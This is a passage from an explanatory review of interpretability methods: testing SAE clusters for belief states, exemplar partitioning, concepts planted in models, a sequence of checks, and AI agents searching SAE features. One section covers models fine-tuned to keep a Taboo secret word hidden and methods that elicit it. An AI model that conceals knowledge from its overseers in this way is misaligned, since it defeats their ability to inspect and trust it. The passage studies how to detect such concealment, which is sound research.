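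Levinson steered by pushing activations from one corner towards another, and had the judge decide whether the new text matched the target's description. He tried three strengths and three durations, and the score of 0.419 comes from the best of the nine combinations. The best null cluster, chosen in the same way, scored 0.358. If steering worked equally well on real and null clusters, a real cluster would still have the highest of the 11 scores 73% of the time. Steering between the first-person and third-person corners gave a more specific result, succeeding 67% of the time in one direction and 43% in the other.

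The other four clusters that passed the predictive test were never steered, because Levinson steered only clusters for which the judge could match at least 15% of the texts to their descriptions at two or more corners. So 768_596 was the only cluster that could have passed both tests, and the agreement between them is less remarkable than it sounds.

A low steering score wouldn't have ruled those four out. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE feature in many contexts and found that the effects on the output rarely pointed in a consistent direction. Steering with a fixed vector can therefore fail in some contexts even if the label is right.

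### The other four clusters

Cluster 512_181 has the best predictive results but a low confidence rating. Its corners supposedly hold content words, function words, and either technical terms or prepositions. Levinson suggests that the cluster may encode a real variable that is hard to recognise in short texts, or that its 26 features may capture several overlapping distinctions that together predict well without forming one mixture.

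In cluster 512_229, the corners for simple and complex syntax both depend almost entirely on the same feature, whose automatic label is about numbers and procedures in formal documents, so they probably differ mainly in how strongly that feature is active. One feature with weak and strong values, plus some others for dates and figures, could produce this triangle without any hidden states.

Both clusters are worth testing further, but neither has a label firm enough for us to predict where a new text should fall. Levinson suggests that in 512_471 and 512_504, which passed only in the interior, one feature dominates at each corner and the mixture matters only between corners. A real simplex could produce this pattern, so these two may be better candidates than 768_596.

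### What the search could have missed

The eight failures don't show that Gemma-2-9B lacks belief states of this kind, because Levinson examined only one of its layers. Shai and colleagues found that belief states can be spread over several layers. When they studied a process in which different belief states can give the same next-token predictions, the full pattern appeared only when they combined the activations from all the layers.

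The SAE can also obscure a real shape. Bhalla and colleagues call it "tiling" when each feature covers a patch of a continuous shape, so finding separate features doesn't settle whether a shape underlies them. In their experiments with known shapes, a small group of features captured each shape best at an intermediate level of sparsity. When more features could be active at once, many redundant features represented the same shape and each became less specific. Clustering the feature directions could then put parts of one simplex into different groups.

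Levinson presents the results as preliminary and says they do not confirm that the coordinates are probabilities of hidden states. Confirming this would require texts reliably labelled with where each should lie in the simplex, and Levinson knew of no such dataset for variables like grammatical person or the specificity of a reference. One way to make labelled text is to plant a hidden variable in it, as Jerpelea (2026) did a few months later in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*.

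## Testing the procedure on concepts planted in advance

When researchers plant a concept in a model or its training text, they know what a search should find, so they can measure how often a procedure misses it. Null clusters measure only false positives. Without a miss rate, failures are hard to interpret. Eight of Levinson's 13 candidates failed the main test, either because they encoded no belief state or because the test was too weak to detect one.

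Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain concept, and a search for it finds nothing. If the same search finds nine out of ten planted concepts and never gives a false alarm, the chance falls to 9%. If it finds only one in ten, the chance falls only to 47%.

### Growing regions from stored examples

Jessica Rumbelow tested a clustering method on planted concepts in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The method goes through the activations once, in order. The first activation becomes an exemplar, a stored example that defines a region. Each later activation joins the region of its nearest exemplar if that exemplar is within a fixed distance. Otherwise, the activation becomes the exemplar of a new region. Exemplars never move. Unlike in k-means, a single unusual activation is enough to start a region.

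Rumbelow samples pairs of activations and sets the distance threshold at a chosen percentile, p, of the distances within pairs. At p = 10, 10% of the pairs are closer together than the threshold. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on text from the Pile, p = 10 gave 203 regions and p = 1 gave 20,295. The researcher no longer picks the number of regions directly, but still has to decide how finely to divide the activations.

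The process stops when a batch of 16,384 activations produces no new region, which can happen before rare patterns appear. The p = 10 run stopped after 344,064 activations, so a pattern that occurs once per million tokens had only about a 29% chance of appearing. The p = 1 run used about 15 million activations.

The regions also depend on the order in which the data arrive. Suppose three points lie at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 on a line and the threshold is 1. If they arrive from left to right, 0 and 1.6 become exemplars and there are two regions. If 0.8 arrives first, the other two join its region and there is only one.

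### A secret word in 21 models

The planted concepts came from models that other researchers had trained to play a game like Taboo. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on conversations in which the assistant gives hints about a word, such as "smile", but never says it. The user never guesses the word either, so the model has to infer it from the hints. A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), checked that the models had learned the secret word. When asked for hints about any word they liked, the fine-tuned models hinted at the secret word about as reliably as the original model did when the prompt stated it.

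Rumbelow tested 21 of these models, each with a different word. For each one, she took 500 game transcripts and recorded activations at layer 32, at the two formatting tokens that open every assistant turn. These tokens are always the same, so they don't reveal the word. She built regions from the activations with p = 12, then ran the original model on the same transcripts. She selected as candidates the regions that contained activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the original, which didn't require knowing the secret word.

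To read a candidate region, she ranked every token in the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the region's mean. For the "flame" model, one region gave "flame" and "flames". The latest version of the paper reports the results by several standards:

| What counts as success | Models, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| The word ranks first in some candidate region | 12 |
| The word is in the top four tokens of some candidate region | 17 |
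| The top tokens of some candidate region are recognisably related to the word | 19 |
| The word is in the top four tokens of one of the two regions with the largest excess of fine-tuned activations | 13 |

The 19 include "book", whose region gave "novels", and "song", whose region gave "musicians" and "singers". For "rock" and "salt", Rumbelow found no readable region at layer 32 or at six other layers.

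The counts of 12, 17 and 19 are of models in which any candidate region revealed the word. Rumbelow chose the best region for each model after looking for the word among the candidates, which requires knowing the word. The count of 13 is closer to what someone who didn't know the word would achieve, because the two regions were chosen by a rule that doesn't use it. With only 21 models, that count is compatible with a true success rate from about 41% to 79%.

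Rumbelow also had another language model guess the secret from the top-ranked region's tokens. This improved the results for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but worsened them for "chair" and "flag". The region for "chair" gave the tokens "Sure" and "OK", and the guesser often answered "banner" for "flag".

A null baseline would be useful, especially for the count of 19, because a reader who knows that the planted word is "book" will easily see "novels" as a match. One could shuffle the planted words among the models, so that readers judge, for example, whether the regions from the "moon" model are related to "book". This would show how often readers see a match for a word that wasn't planted in the model.

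The choice of layer also relied on earlier work by Cywiński and colleagues, who had found that layer 32 often reveals the secret word. Rumbelow tried seven layers for "gold". The word ranked in the top three at layers 16, 28, 32 and 36, but below 8,000th at layers 20, 24 and 40. A researcher who started at layer 20 could have concluded that the model had no such concept.

The secret word is also easy to find without clustering. In the first Taboo study, a separate language model that saw only the hints guessed the word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the models. The logit lens's top five tokens included it at least once in ten attempts for 75% of them. These figures and Rumbelow's are based on different numbers of guesses, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that the word strongly influenced the models' output, which probably made it easier to find in the activations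 too.

### Two colours in one activation

In a smaller test, Rumbelow planted two properties in each prompt. Each prompt had a number, a colour in brackets and a different colour at the end, as in "40 (blue) red". She clustered Gemma-2-2B's activations at the last token.

A large threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour, and a smaller one gave six, one for each ordered pair of colours. Reducing the threshold never produced a single region for "blue in brackets" regardless of the final colour. As in k-means, the final colour determined the groups because it had more influence on the distances, and the bracketed colour could only subdivide them.

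The activations still contained information about the bracketed colour. With three regions, the nearest one matched the final colour and the second nearest matched the bracketed one. A label based only on region membership would miss this, so it helps to check the second and third closest regions too.

### Regions that return under another data order

A region that appears only when the data arrive in one order is a poor candidate for a concept. To test which regions are stable, Rumbelow built five sets of regions at each of three thresholds, changing only the order of the data. For each pair of sets, she matched the regions one to one so that their means were as similar as possible overall. A region's stability is its average cosine similarity to its matches.

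She also proposed a statistic that predicts stability from a single run,

D = log₁₀(n c²)

where n is the number of members and c is their coherence, which is higher when they point in similar directions. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 has D = 2.4, while one with 100 members and a coherence of 0.9 has D = 1.9.

The rank correlation between D and stability was 0.67 to 0.69, depending on the threshold. Most of this correlation comes from the number of members, which alone gave correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. Coherence alone gave 0.30 to 0.43. In the fifth of regions with the highest D, the average similarity to a match was 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 in the lowest fifth. D is therefore useful for deciding which regions to read first, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular region will return.

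Even an average of 0.6 may be less reassuring than it seems. Each finished set covers nearly all the activations, so any region is likely to have a fairly close neighbour in another set. Comparing each region's match with its second-best alternative would show how much of the similarity is due to this broad coverage.

Filtering by D can also remove the right answer. The region that revealed "cloud" had only five members, so its D was at most 0.7. And a stable region doesn't necessarily encode anything interesting, since a region containing only the word "in" would probably reappear every time.

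### A detection benchmark that word counts nearly match

Rumbelow also used AxBench, a benchmark with texts labelled for 500 concepts. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, Exemplar Partitioning averaged 0.937 in the latest version of the paper. The best SAE method scored 0.911, and a supervised probe scored 0.946.

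However, a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and ignores their order, reaches 0.931 without using the model's activations. The regions score just 0.006 higher. The May 2026 version of the paper reported 0.881 for the regions with the same model and layer, so their score changed between versions by about nine times that margin.

A method that scores worse than word counting on this benchmark has lost information that was available in the text. A high score is harder to interpret, because a region that responds to "plaintiff" and "appellant" could score well on a concept such as court judgments without encoding anything more general than those words.

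A better test would use the concepts on which the bag-of-words classifier does badly, or texts that use a concept's typical words without the concept. For court judgments, such a text could be a novel in which a character complains about the plaintiff next door. Even then, a high score wouldn't show that a researcher would correctly name the best-matching region after reading it without a list of concepts.

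### A hidden ring in ordinary-looking text

Jerpelea planted a hidden variable, which is much less conspicuous than a secret word. The variable had eight states arranged in a ring. At each token, it had a 95% chance of staying in its state and a 2.5% chance of moving to each neighbouring state, so it stayed in one state for about 20 tokens on average. Each state corresponded to one SAE direction, and Jerpelea steered the teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, along the current state's direction at every token while it generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. He chose directions that were unrelated to one another and hard to recognise in the text.

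Jerpelea then trained a student, a new transformer with 110 million parameters, on this text alone. Because he controlled the steering, he could calculate the best possible estimate of the hidden state at every token. This calculation, the "optimal observer," uses the transition probabilities and the teacher's predictions in each state. The state it gave the highest probability was correct 76.2% of the time.

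At the student's best layer, a linear probe explained 49% of the variation in the observer's probabilities. The state it rated most likely was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But a control student did nearly as well, with 41% and about 52%, after training on text that used the same eight directions but let the state jump to any of the other seven states. So most of the student's success came from recognising the states, and only the remainder could come from learning the ring.

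To see how the student arranged the states, Jerpelea averaged its activations for each one. In a plot of the first two principal components, the eight centroids formed a ring in the right order. He recognised that this result could be misleading, because the activations can still contain information about the previous state, which is always a neighbour. For example, they can still contain information about state 2 just after the variable moves to state 3.

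A little of this leakage is enough to produce a ring where none exists. Suppose the eight states have directions at right angles to one another, but each centroid is a mixture of 80% its own direction and 10% each neighbour's. The squared distance between neighbours is then 1.00, compared with at least 1.30 for any other pair, and the centroids form a perfect ring in the first two principal components.

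Jerpelea therefore recalculated the centroids from the part of each document before the first change of state. The ring disappeared from the plot. He then searched for a plane in which the centroids followed the ring, and the best fit explained 38% of the variation between them. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible ways to order eight states around a ring. For both control students, including one trained on unsteered text, the true order ranked in the middle.

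The rank is strong evidence that the student learned something about the order, but the effect is modest. For any eight points, the average fit over all 2,520 orders is 2/7, or 29%, so the true order explains about 9 percentage points more than average.

Some leakage may also remain. The student's input never rules out that the state has already changed, so a good predictor would always give neighbouring states some probability. Averaging the activations would then pull the centroids of neighbouring states towards each other, even if the states had no layout. Using only tokens on which the optimal observer gives one state nearly all the probability would reduce this problem.

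Jerpelea also used the known states to calculate the centroids and the known order to find the plane. The experiment therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that a search without labels would find it. Since the ring isn't visible in the leading components, k-means could easily miss it. Running k-means, neighbor distance minimization or Levinson's procedure on this student would measure how well each method finds a weak variable.

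### From planted concepts to natural ones

A method that misses an easy planted concept will probably miss natural concepts of similar or lesser strength. Finding the planted concept is weaker evidence that the method will find natural ones, because the way researchers plant a concept can make it unusually easy to find.

In an early draft of their follow-up, for example, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made methods that read the activations "unrealistically effective". They then added ten times as much unrelated chat. The revised study trained models for only three words, "gold", "moon" and "flag", so many of Rumbelow's 21 models may have been trained without the added chat. Cywiński and colleagues also warn that secrets which arise more naturally may be spread more widely through a model's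 activations.

The results also depend on the choice of text. A Taboo model asked directly for its secret word can refuse without using the word internally, and methods that read activations worked less well in that case. Rumbelow used transcripts of the game, in which the model needs the word for nearly every hint. A model may seldom use a concept as strongly on ordinary web text.

Rumbelow's test also benefited from a copy of the model from before anyone planted the concept. Researchers studying a natural concept such as "court judgments" have no otherwise identical model that lacks it. An untrained copy is a poor substitute because it also lacks everything else the model learned. Each secret was also a single common word, so one token could name it, whereas many natural concepts need a phrase or a rule.

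Jerpelea's variable avoids some of these problems, because it is faint and no single word names it. But it is artificial in another way, because he imposed the ring on unrelated directions, while the states of a natural variable usually have related meanings. He tested only one teacher, one ring and one set of directions, and he didn't intervene on the student to see whether it uses the ring.

Planting the same concept at several strengths would make the results easier to apply to natural concepts. Jerpelea could vary how strongly he steers the teacher, and Cywiński and colleagues could vary the amount of unrelated chat. Researchers could then record the weakest version each search finds. If a probe for a natural concept explains much less of the variation in the activations than a probe for that weakest version does, failing to find the natural concept is weak evidence that the model lacks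 it.

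## How to run a small exploration and when to stop

Most candidate concepts fail, and few researchers have time to test every one fully. Of the 13 clusters that Levinson selected, only one had some support from both prediction and steering. It therefore makes sense to set a time limit and run the quickest tests first. But a long series of strict tests will also reject real concepts.

### Exploring and testing

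Neel Nanda leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than 20 papers. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he separates exploring from testing a hypothesis. Exploring is meant to gain information quickly. Researchers can run many rough experiments without a hypothesis or a plan, as long as they keep learning something. Testing begins when they can write down a specific claim and say what evidence would show it is true or false. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck early in a project because they believe they should be testing a hypothesis when they are still exploring.

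Reading snippets from 50 clusters is exploration. It can suggest a claim to test, such as "This cluster contains 'in' after verbs of birth, death or residence." A researcher who confuses exploring with testing may treat a striking set of snippets as a result and never test the claim.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, recommends fixing the length of an exploration in advance and stepping back every few days to ask what it has produced. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a research direction is working. When the time is up, the researcher looks for an objective task that could confirm the finding. If there isn't one, the team suggests either moving on or extending the exploration once, again for a fixed time. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that most things a researcher could try are not fruitful, so it helps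 to fail fast.

The objective task can be a simple prediction. In one of the team's examples, two researchers studying hallucination found SAE features that seemed to be active on names the model had learned facts about. They tested whether steering with these features changed whether the model answered questions or declined to, and it did. The team prefers tests like this, which change the model's behaviour, to evidence consisting only of features and their labels.

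This is one experienced researcher's view, and others work differently. A Google DeepMind post says a project under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before finding anything that led to an objective task. The post acknowledges that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started from such a task, but attributes the team's success partly to early access to new models and good judgement, which many readers won't have. David Bau, another interpretability researcher, replied to Nanda's advice in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with a story about Venetian glassmaking.

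### How much text to record

An activation from Qwen2.5-7B is a list of 3,584 numbers. At two bytes per number, one million activations take up

1,000,000 · 3,584 · 2 bytes ≈ 7.2 GB

which fits in the memory of many ordinary computers. Computing time isn't a serious obstacle either. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, so running all 25 million tokens of the Qwen exploration takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A graphics processor that manages 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about an hour.

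Keeping 20 tokens from each of 50,000 documents is better than keeping 500 from each of 2,000, because tokens from the same document tend to share a topic and style. The model has to process more text, but the storage is the same.

A million activations are enough to study common concepts but not rare ones. A concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 will appear about ten times. If it tends to repeat within a document, as the name of a chess opening does, all ten examples may come from two or three documents. Ten examples are also far too few to form their own cluster in a run like the one on Qwen.

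Collecting 500 examples of a concept that appears about once every 100,000 tokens would take 50 million tokens, and storing all their activations would take 358 GB. The researcher can instead assign each new token to its nearest centroid and store only the cluster's number and the distance, which takes about six bytes per token, or 300 MB in total. The researcher can still save the full activation of any token far from every centroid, since those tokens may include examples of a concept that has no cluster of its own.

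### Six checks in order of cost

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt gives a rule for ordering the steps of a project when all of them have to succeed. If a step takes time T and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is

λ = −ln p / T

and the steps with the highest rates come first. Suppose a blind reading takes 20 minutes and 80% of clusters pass it, while a patching test takes four hours and 30% pass. The rates are 0.011 and 0.005 per minute, so the reading should come first even though patching eliminates more clusters. The formula assumes that a failure can show up at any point during a step. If it shows up only at the end, the quantity to compare is (1 − p)/T, which gives the same order here.

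The table applies this idea in a proposed sequence of tests from the cases above. Nobody has measured how well the whole sequence works. The effort estimates are guesses that assume one person with one graphics processor and 50 clusters.

| Check | Cost | Stop if | Continue if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial causes | Minutes for all 50 | One token, position, source or unusual length accounts for nearly all members | None of them does, or several clusters share the same token |
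| Blind reading | 20 minutes per cluster | The reader finds the real set in 14 or fewer of 20 trials | The reader finds it in 15 or more |
| Second corpus | Two hours of computing, then 10 minutes per cluster | Many tokens lie close to the centroid but have another theme | Tokens close to the centroid fit the label |
| Second seed | A few hours of computing | The members scatter over clusters with other themes | Most members end up together again |
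| Null baseline | Half a day for all 50 | Null clusters do as well | The candidate does clearly better |
| One patching test | Half a day per cluster | The output changes no more than after a control patch | The output changes as the label predicts, and more than after the control |

Patching all 50 clusters would take 25 working days, well over the two weeks that Nanda's team allows. If the earlier checks leave six clusters, patching them takes three days. The second seed and the null baseline take about as long for one cluster as for 50, and they can run overnight before the reading is finished.

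#### Trivial causes

A script can compare each cluster with the whole corpus on the share of its most common token, the positions of its members in their documents, the number of sources they come from, and their typical vector length before normalising. With hundreds of members, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies thresholds for both significance and size in its automated search for features.

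The count should also cover pieces of words. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE feature that detected the letters "cat" rather than the concept. Its activation was 32.9 on sentences about cats, but it also reached 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter".

If a cluster contains only the word "in", that word is its label, and there is usually nothing more to find. If other clusters also contain "in", exploring further is worthwhile because something other than the word must separate them.

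#### Blind reading

In each trial, the reader has to pick the cluster's snippets over a random set, as the judge did in the Qwen run. Blinding matters because both annotators in the BERT study saw a pattern in 14% of random sets. At that rate, an unblinded reader would find a theme in seven of 50 meaningless clusters.

Someone who guesses on every trial gets 15 or more of 20 right with probability

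Σ C(20, i) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

where i runs from 15 to 20. About one of 50 meaningless clusters will therefore pass, and the chance that at least one does is 65%.

Requiring 18 correct answers would nearly eliminate these false passes, but it would also reject many clusters with subtle themes. If a theme lets the reader choose correctly 75% of the time, the cluster has a 62% chance of reaching 15 and only a 9% chance of reaching 18. The lower bar is better at this stage because a false pass wastes only the time spent on the next check, while nobody will look again at a cluster that was wrongly rejected.

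For a published claim, the researcher should use a stricter standard and report how many clusters they read. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted clusters. To keep that share at 5%, it ranks the 50 clusters by p-value, from lowest to highest, and accepts the first i if the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 · i/50. A score of 15 has a p-value of 0.021, so a cluster with that score is accepted only if at least 21 of the 50 clusters score 15 or more. If only three clusters score that high, each needs a higher score for all three to be accepted.

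#### Second corpus and second seed

The test to use on the second corpus is the one with fixed centroids, suggested after the BERT study. If fewer than about 20 tokens lie close to a centroid, the test is inconclusive.

For the second seed, the researcher runs k-means again from a different random start and looks for the new cluster that shares the most members with the old one. Suppose the old cluster has 500 members, the new one has 450, and they share 400. The overlap is then 400/(500 + 450 − 400), or about 0.73. An overlap above one half is a reasonable sign that the group doesn't depend on the starting point. A low overlap needs a closer look, because the new run may have split the old cluster in two or merged it with a neighbour on the same theme.

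#### Null baseline

Correcting for the number of comparisons protects only against chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares the principal components of each layer of a BERT model with random weights to the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05. These correlations are weak, so a correction should remove them. But the paper warns that an effect can be far too large to be chance and still appear in a random network, which only a comparison with such a network can reveal.

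Besides a fully untrained copy of the model, the paper suggests other nulls that are easy to build, such as a model with only some layers randomised or a checkpoint from partway through training. For example, randomising only the layers after the embeddings can show how much of a cluster was already present in the embeddings.

The number of null clusters matters as much as their type. If none of three null clusters passes a test, the true pass rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. If none of 50 passes, the rate is unlikely to be above 6%.

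#### One patching test

The patch needs a control of the same size. Tan and colleagues steer with a random direction as well as with the feature, and have a judge rate how strongly each text expresses the concept. They count only the gain over the random direction or the unmodified model, whichever scores higher. For a cluster of "in" activations from medical text, a good control is the centroid of another "in" cluster.

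Twenty prompts are enough to detect a large effect. Suppose the continuation turns medical in 10 of 20 cases with the medical centroid and in 2 of 20 with the control. If the two patches were equally effective, a difference at least that large in the same direction would occur about 0.7% of the time. A result of 5 against 2 would not be convincing. A cluster that passes is worth testing on a larger set of new prompts. Passing is also the kind of objective result that Nanda's team looks for at the end of an exploration.

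### What stopping early can miss

Even lenient checks can together reject many real concepts. If a real concept has a 90% chance of passing each of the six checks, and the results are independent, it has only a 53% chance of passing them all. So if no cluster passes, that is weak evidence that the layer has no interesting clusters, unless the same checks reliably find planted concepts.

Rare concepts are the easiest to miss because they may not have enough examples to fill 20 blind trials. Small clusters that looked promising are worth listing and revisiting with more text.

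The layer may also be wrong, as layer 20 was for the secret word "gold". It makes sense to repeat the two quickest checks at two or three other layers before abandoning a whole exploration. But this adds comparisons. If the researcher reads 50 clusters at each of four layers, about four meaningless ones will pass the blind reading.

Finally, a cluster can fail the blind reading because the clustering was too coarse and put two clear concepts together. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system accounts for this possibility with SAE features. When "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" did about equally well as labels for one feature, the system reported that the feature had no single meaning. With a cluster, one can run k-means again on its members alone and read the parts separately. Each part counts as another cluster when correcting for multiple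 tests.

### Failures of the candidate and failures of the set-up

Steinhardt warns against concluding too much from one failed experiment. The researcher has tried perhaps 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea, so the failure is weak evidence about the idea until the researcher knows why the experiment failed.

The researcher can reject the label without collecting more data if nearly all members of the cluster are the same token, if tokens from a second corpus lie close to the centroid but have a different theme, or if the label fails on contrast texts. Any new label needs to be tested on new text. If an untrained model separates the same tokens equally well, the label may be accurate, but the cluster isn't evidence that the trained model learned the concept.

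Other failures may be due to the set-up. If a cluster doesn't reappear with a second seed, its borders may have been arbitrary, and changing the number of clusters could make it stable. A patch may have no effect because later tokens had already picked up the information before the patched point, or because another part of the model compensated for the change. The cluster can still be coherent and selective when a patch fails in this way, so the researcher should drop only the claim that the model uses it at that point.

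If every cluster fails the blind reading, the first thing to check is the set-up. Clusters of French text or program code should be easy to recognise, so if even those fail, there is probably a bug, such as snippets that mark the token next to the right one.

### AI agents as explorers

AI agents can already run many of these checks. Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on the reverse problem, in which the concept is known and the agent has to find a feature that matches it. Each agent received a description of a concept, such as Portuguese text, and searched the 131,072 features of an SAE for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. It could write its own texts, see which features were most active on them, and measure any feature before submitting one. Each agent worked on each of 20 concepts three times.

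Tan and colleagues then tested the submitted features on texts that the agents hadn't seen, including easily confused ones such as English text about Portuguese. They also tested a reference feature for each concept, either taken from public examples or chosen by experts.

The agents' features were almost as good as the reference features at telling texts with the concept from texts without it. A random text with the concept activated the best agent's features more strongly than a random text without it about 96.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the reference features. The agents' features were much worse at steering. On a scale from 0 to 4, the best agent's features raised the concept's presence in the output by 1.3 points more than the controls did, compared with 2.3 for the reference features.

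Several agents ran sensible tests and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2 found that its feature for clinical symptoms was strongly active on a medical history without any symptoms, but dismissed this as negligible. Someone who delegates an exploration should therefore ask for the raw measurements and have a script apply the stopping rules.

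The agents' own texts were also a poor substitute for fresh ones. Three agents chose features for Portuguese that were inactive on an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain but active on an English warranty statement. Testing more features and texts didn't reliably improve scores. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score after testing an average of 32 features on 39 texts. Claude Opus 5 used 80 features and 78 texts and scored within half a point of it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 texts and came seventh.

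This benchmark can't show whether agents stop searching when they should, because every concept had a suitable feature and the agent's task was to submit one. To test this, the benchmark could include concepts for which the SAE has no good feature and let agents report that they found nothing.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system finds and labels features. To find them, it groups prompts by their activations, tests which features are more active in one group than in the others, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4.0% of them.

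To label a feature, the system writes 12 texts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and revises the label when the results don't fit. After up to four rounds, one of the revised labels ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. A random ranking of four revised labels and one original would put a revised label first 80% of the time, so these percentages are weak evidence for the improvement Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report. The individual cases are better evidence. For example, the system changed a label about technology and troubleshooting to one about informal French in that context.

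*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes HARP, an agent that starts from an activation without a preselected concept. It searches a database for similar activations, reads their contexts, and averages some of them into a vector for one concept. It then removes that concept from the activation and searches again with what is left. From one activation, it extracted several separate concepts, including song content, artists, and charts and radio. The paper reports that HARP covered 1.9 times as many concepts as SAEs did. Running the agent on an untrained model would show how many concepts HARP names when the model has learned none.
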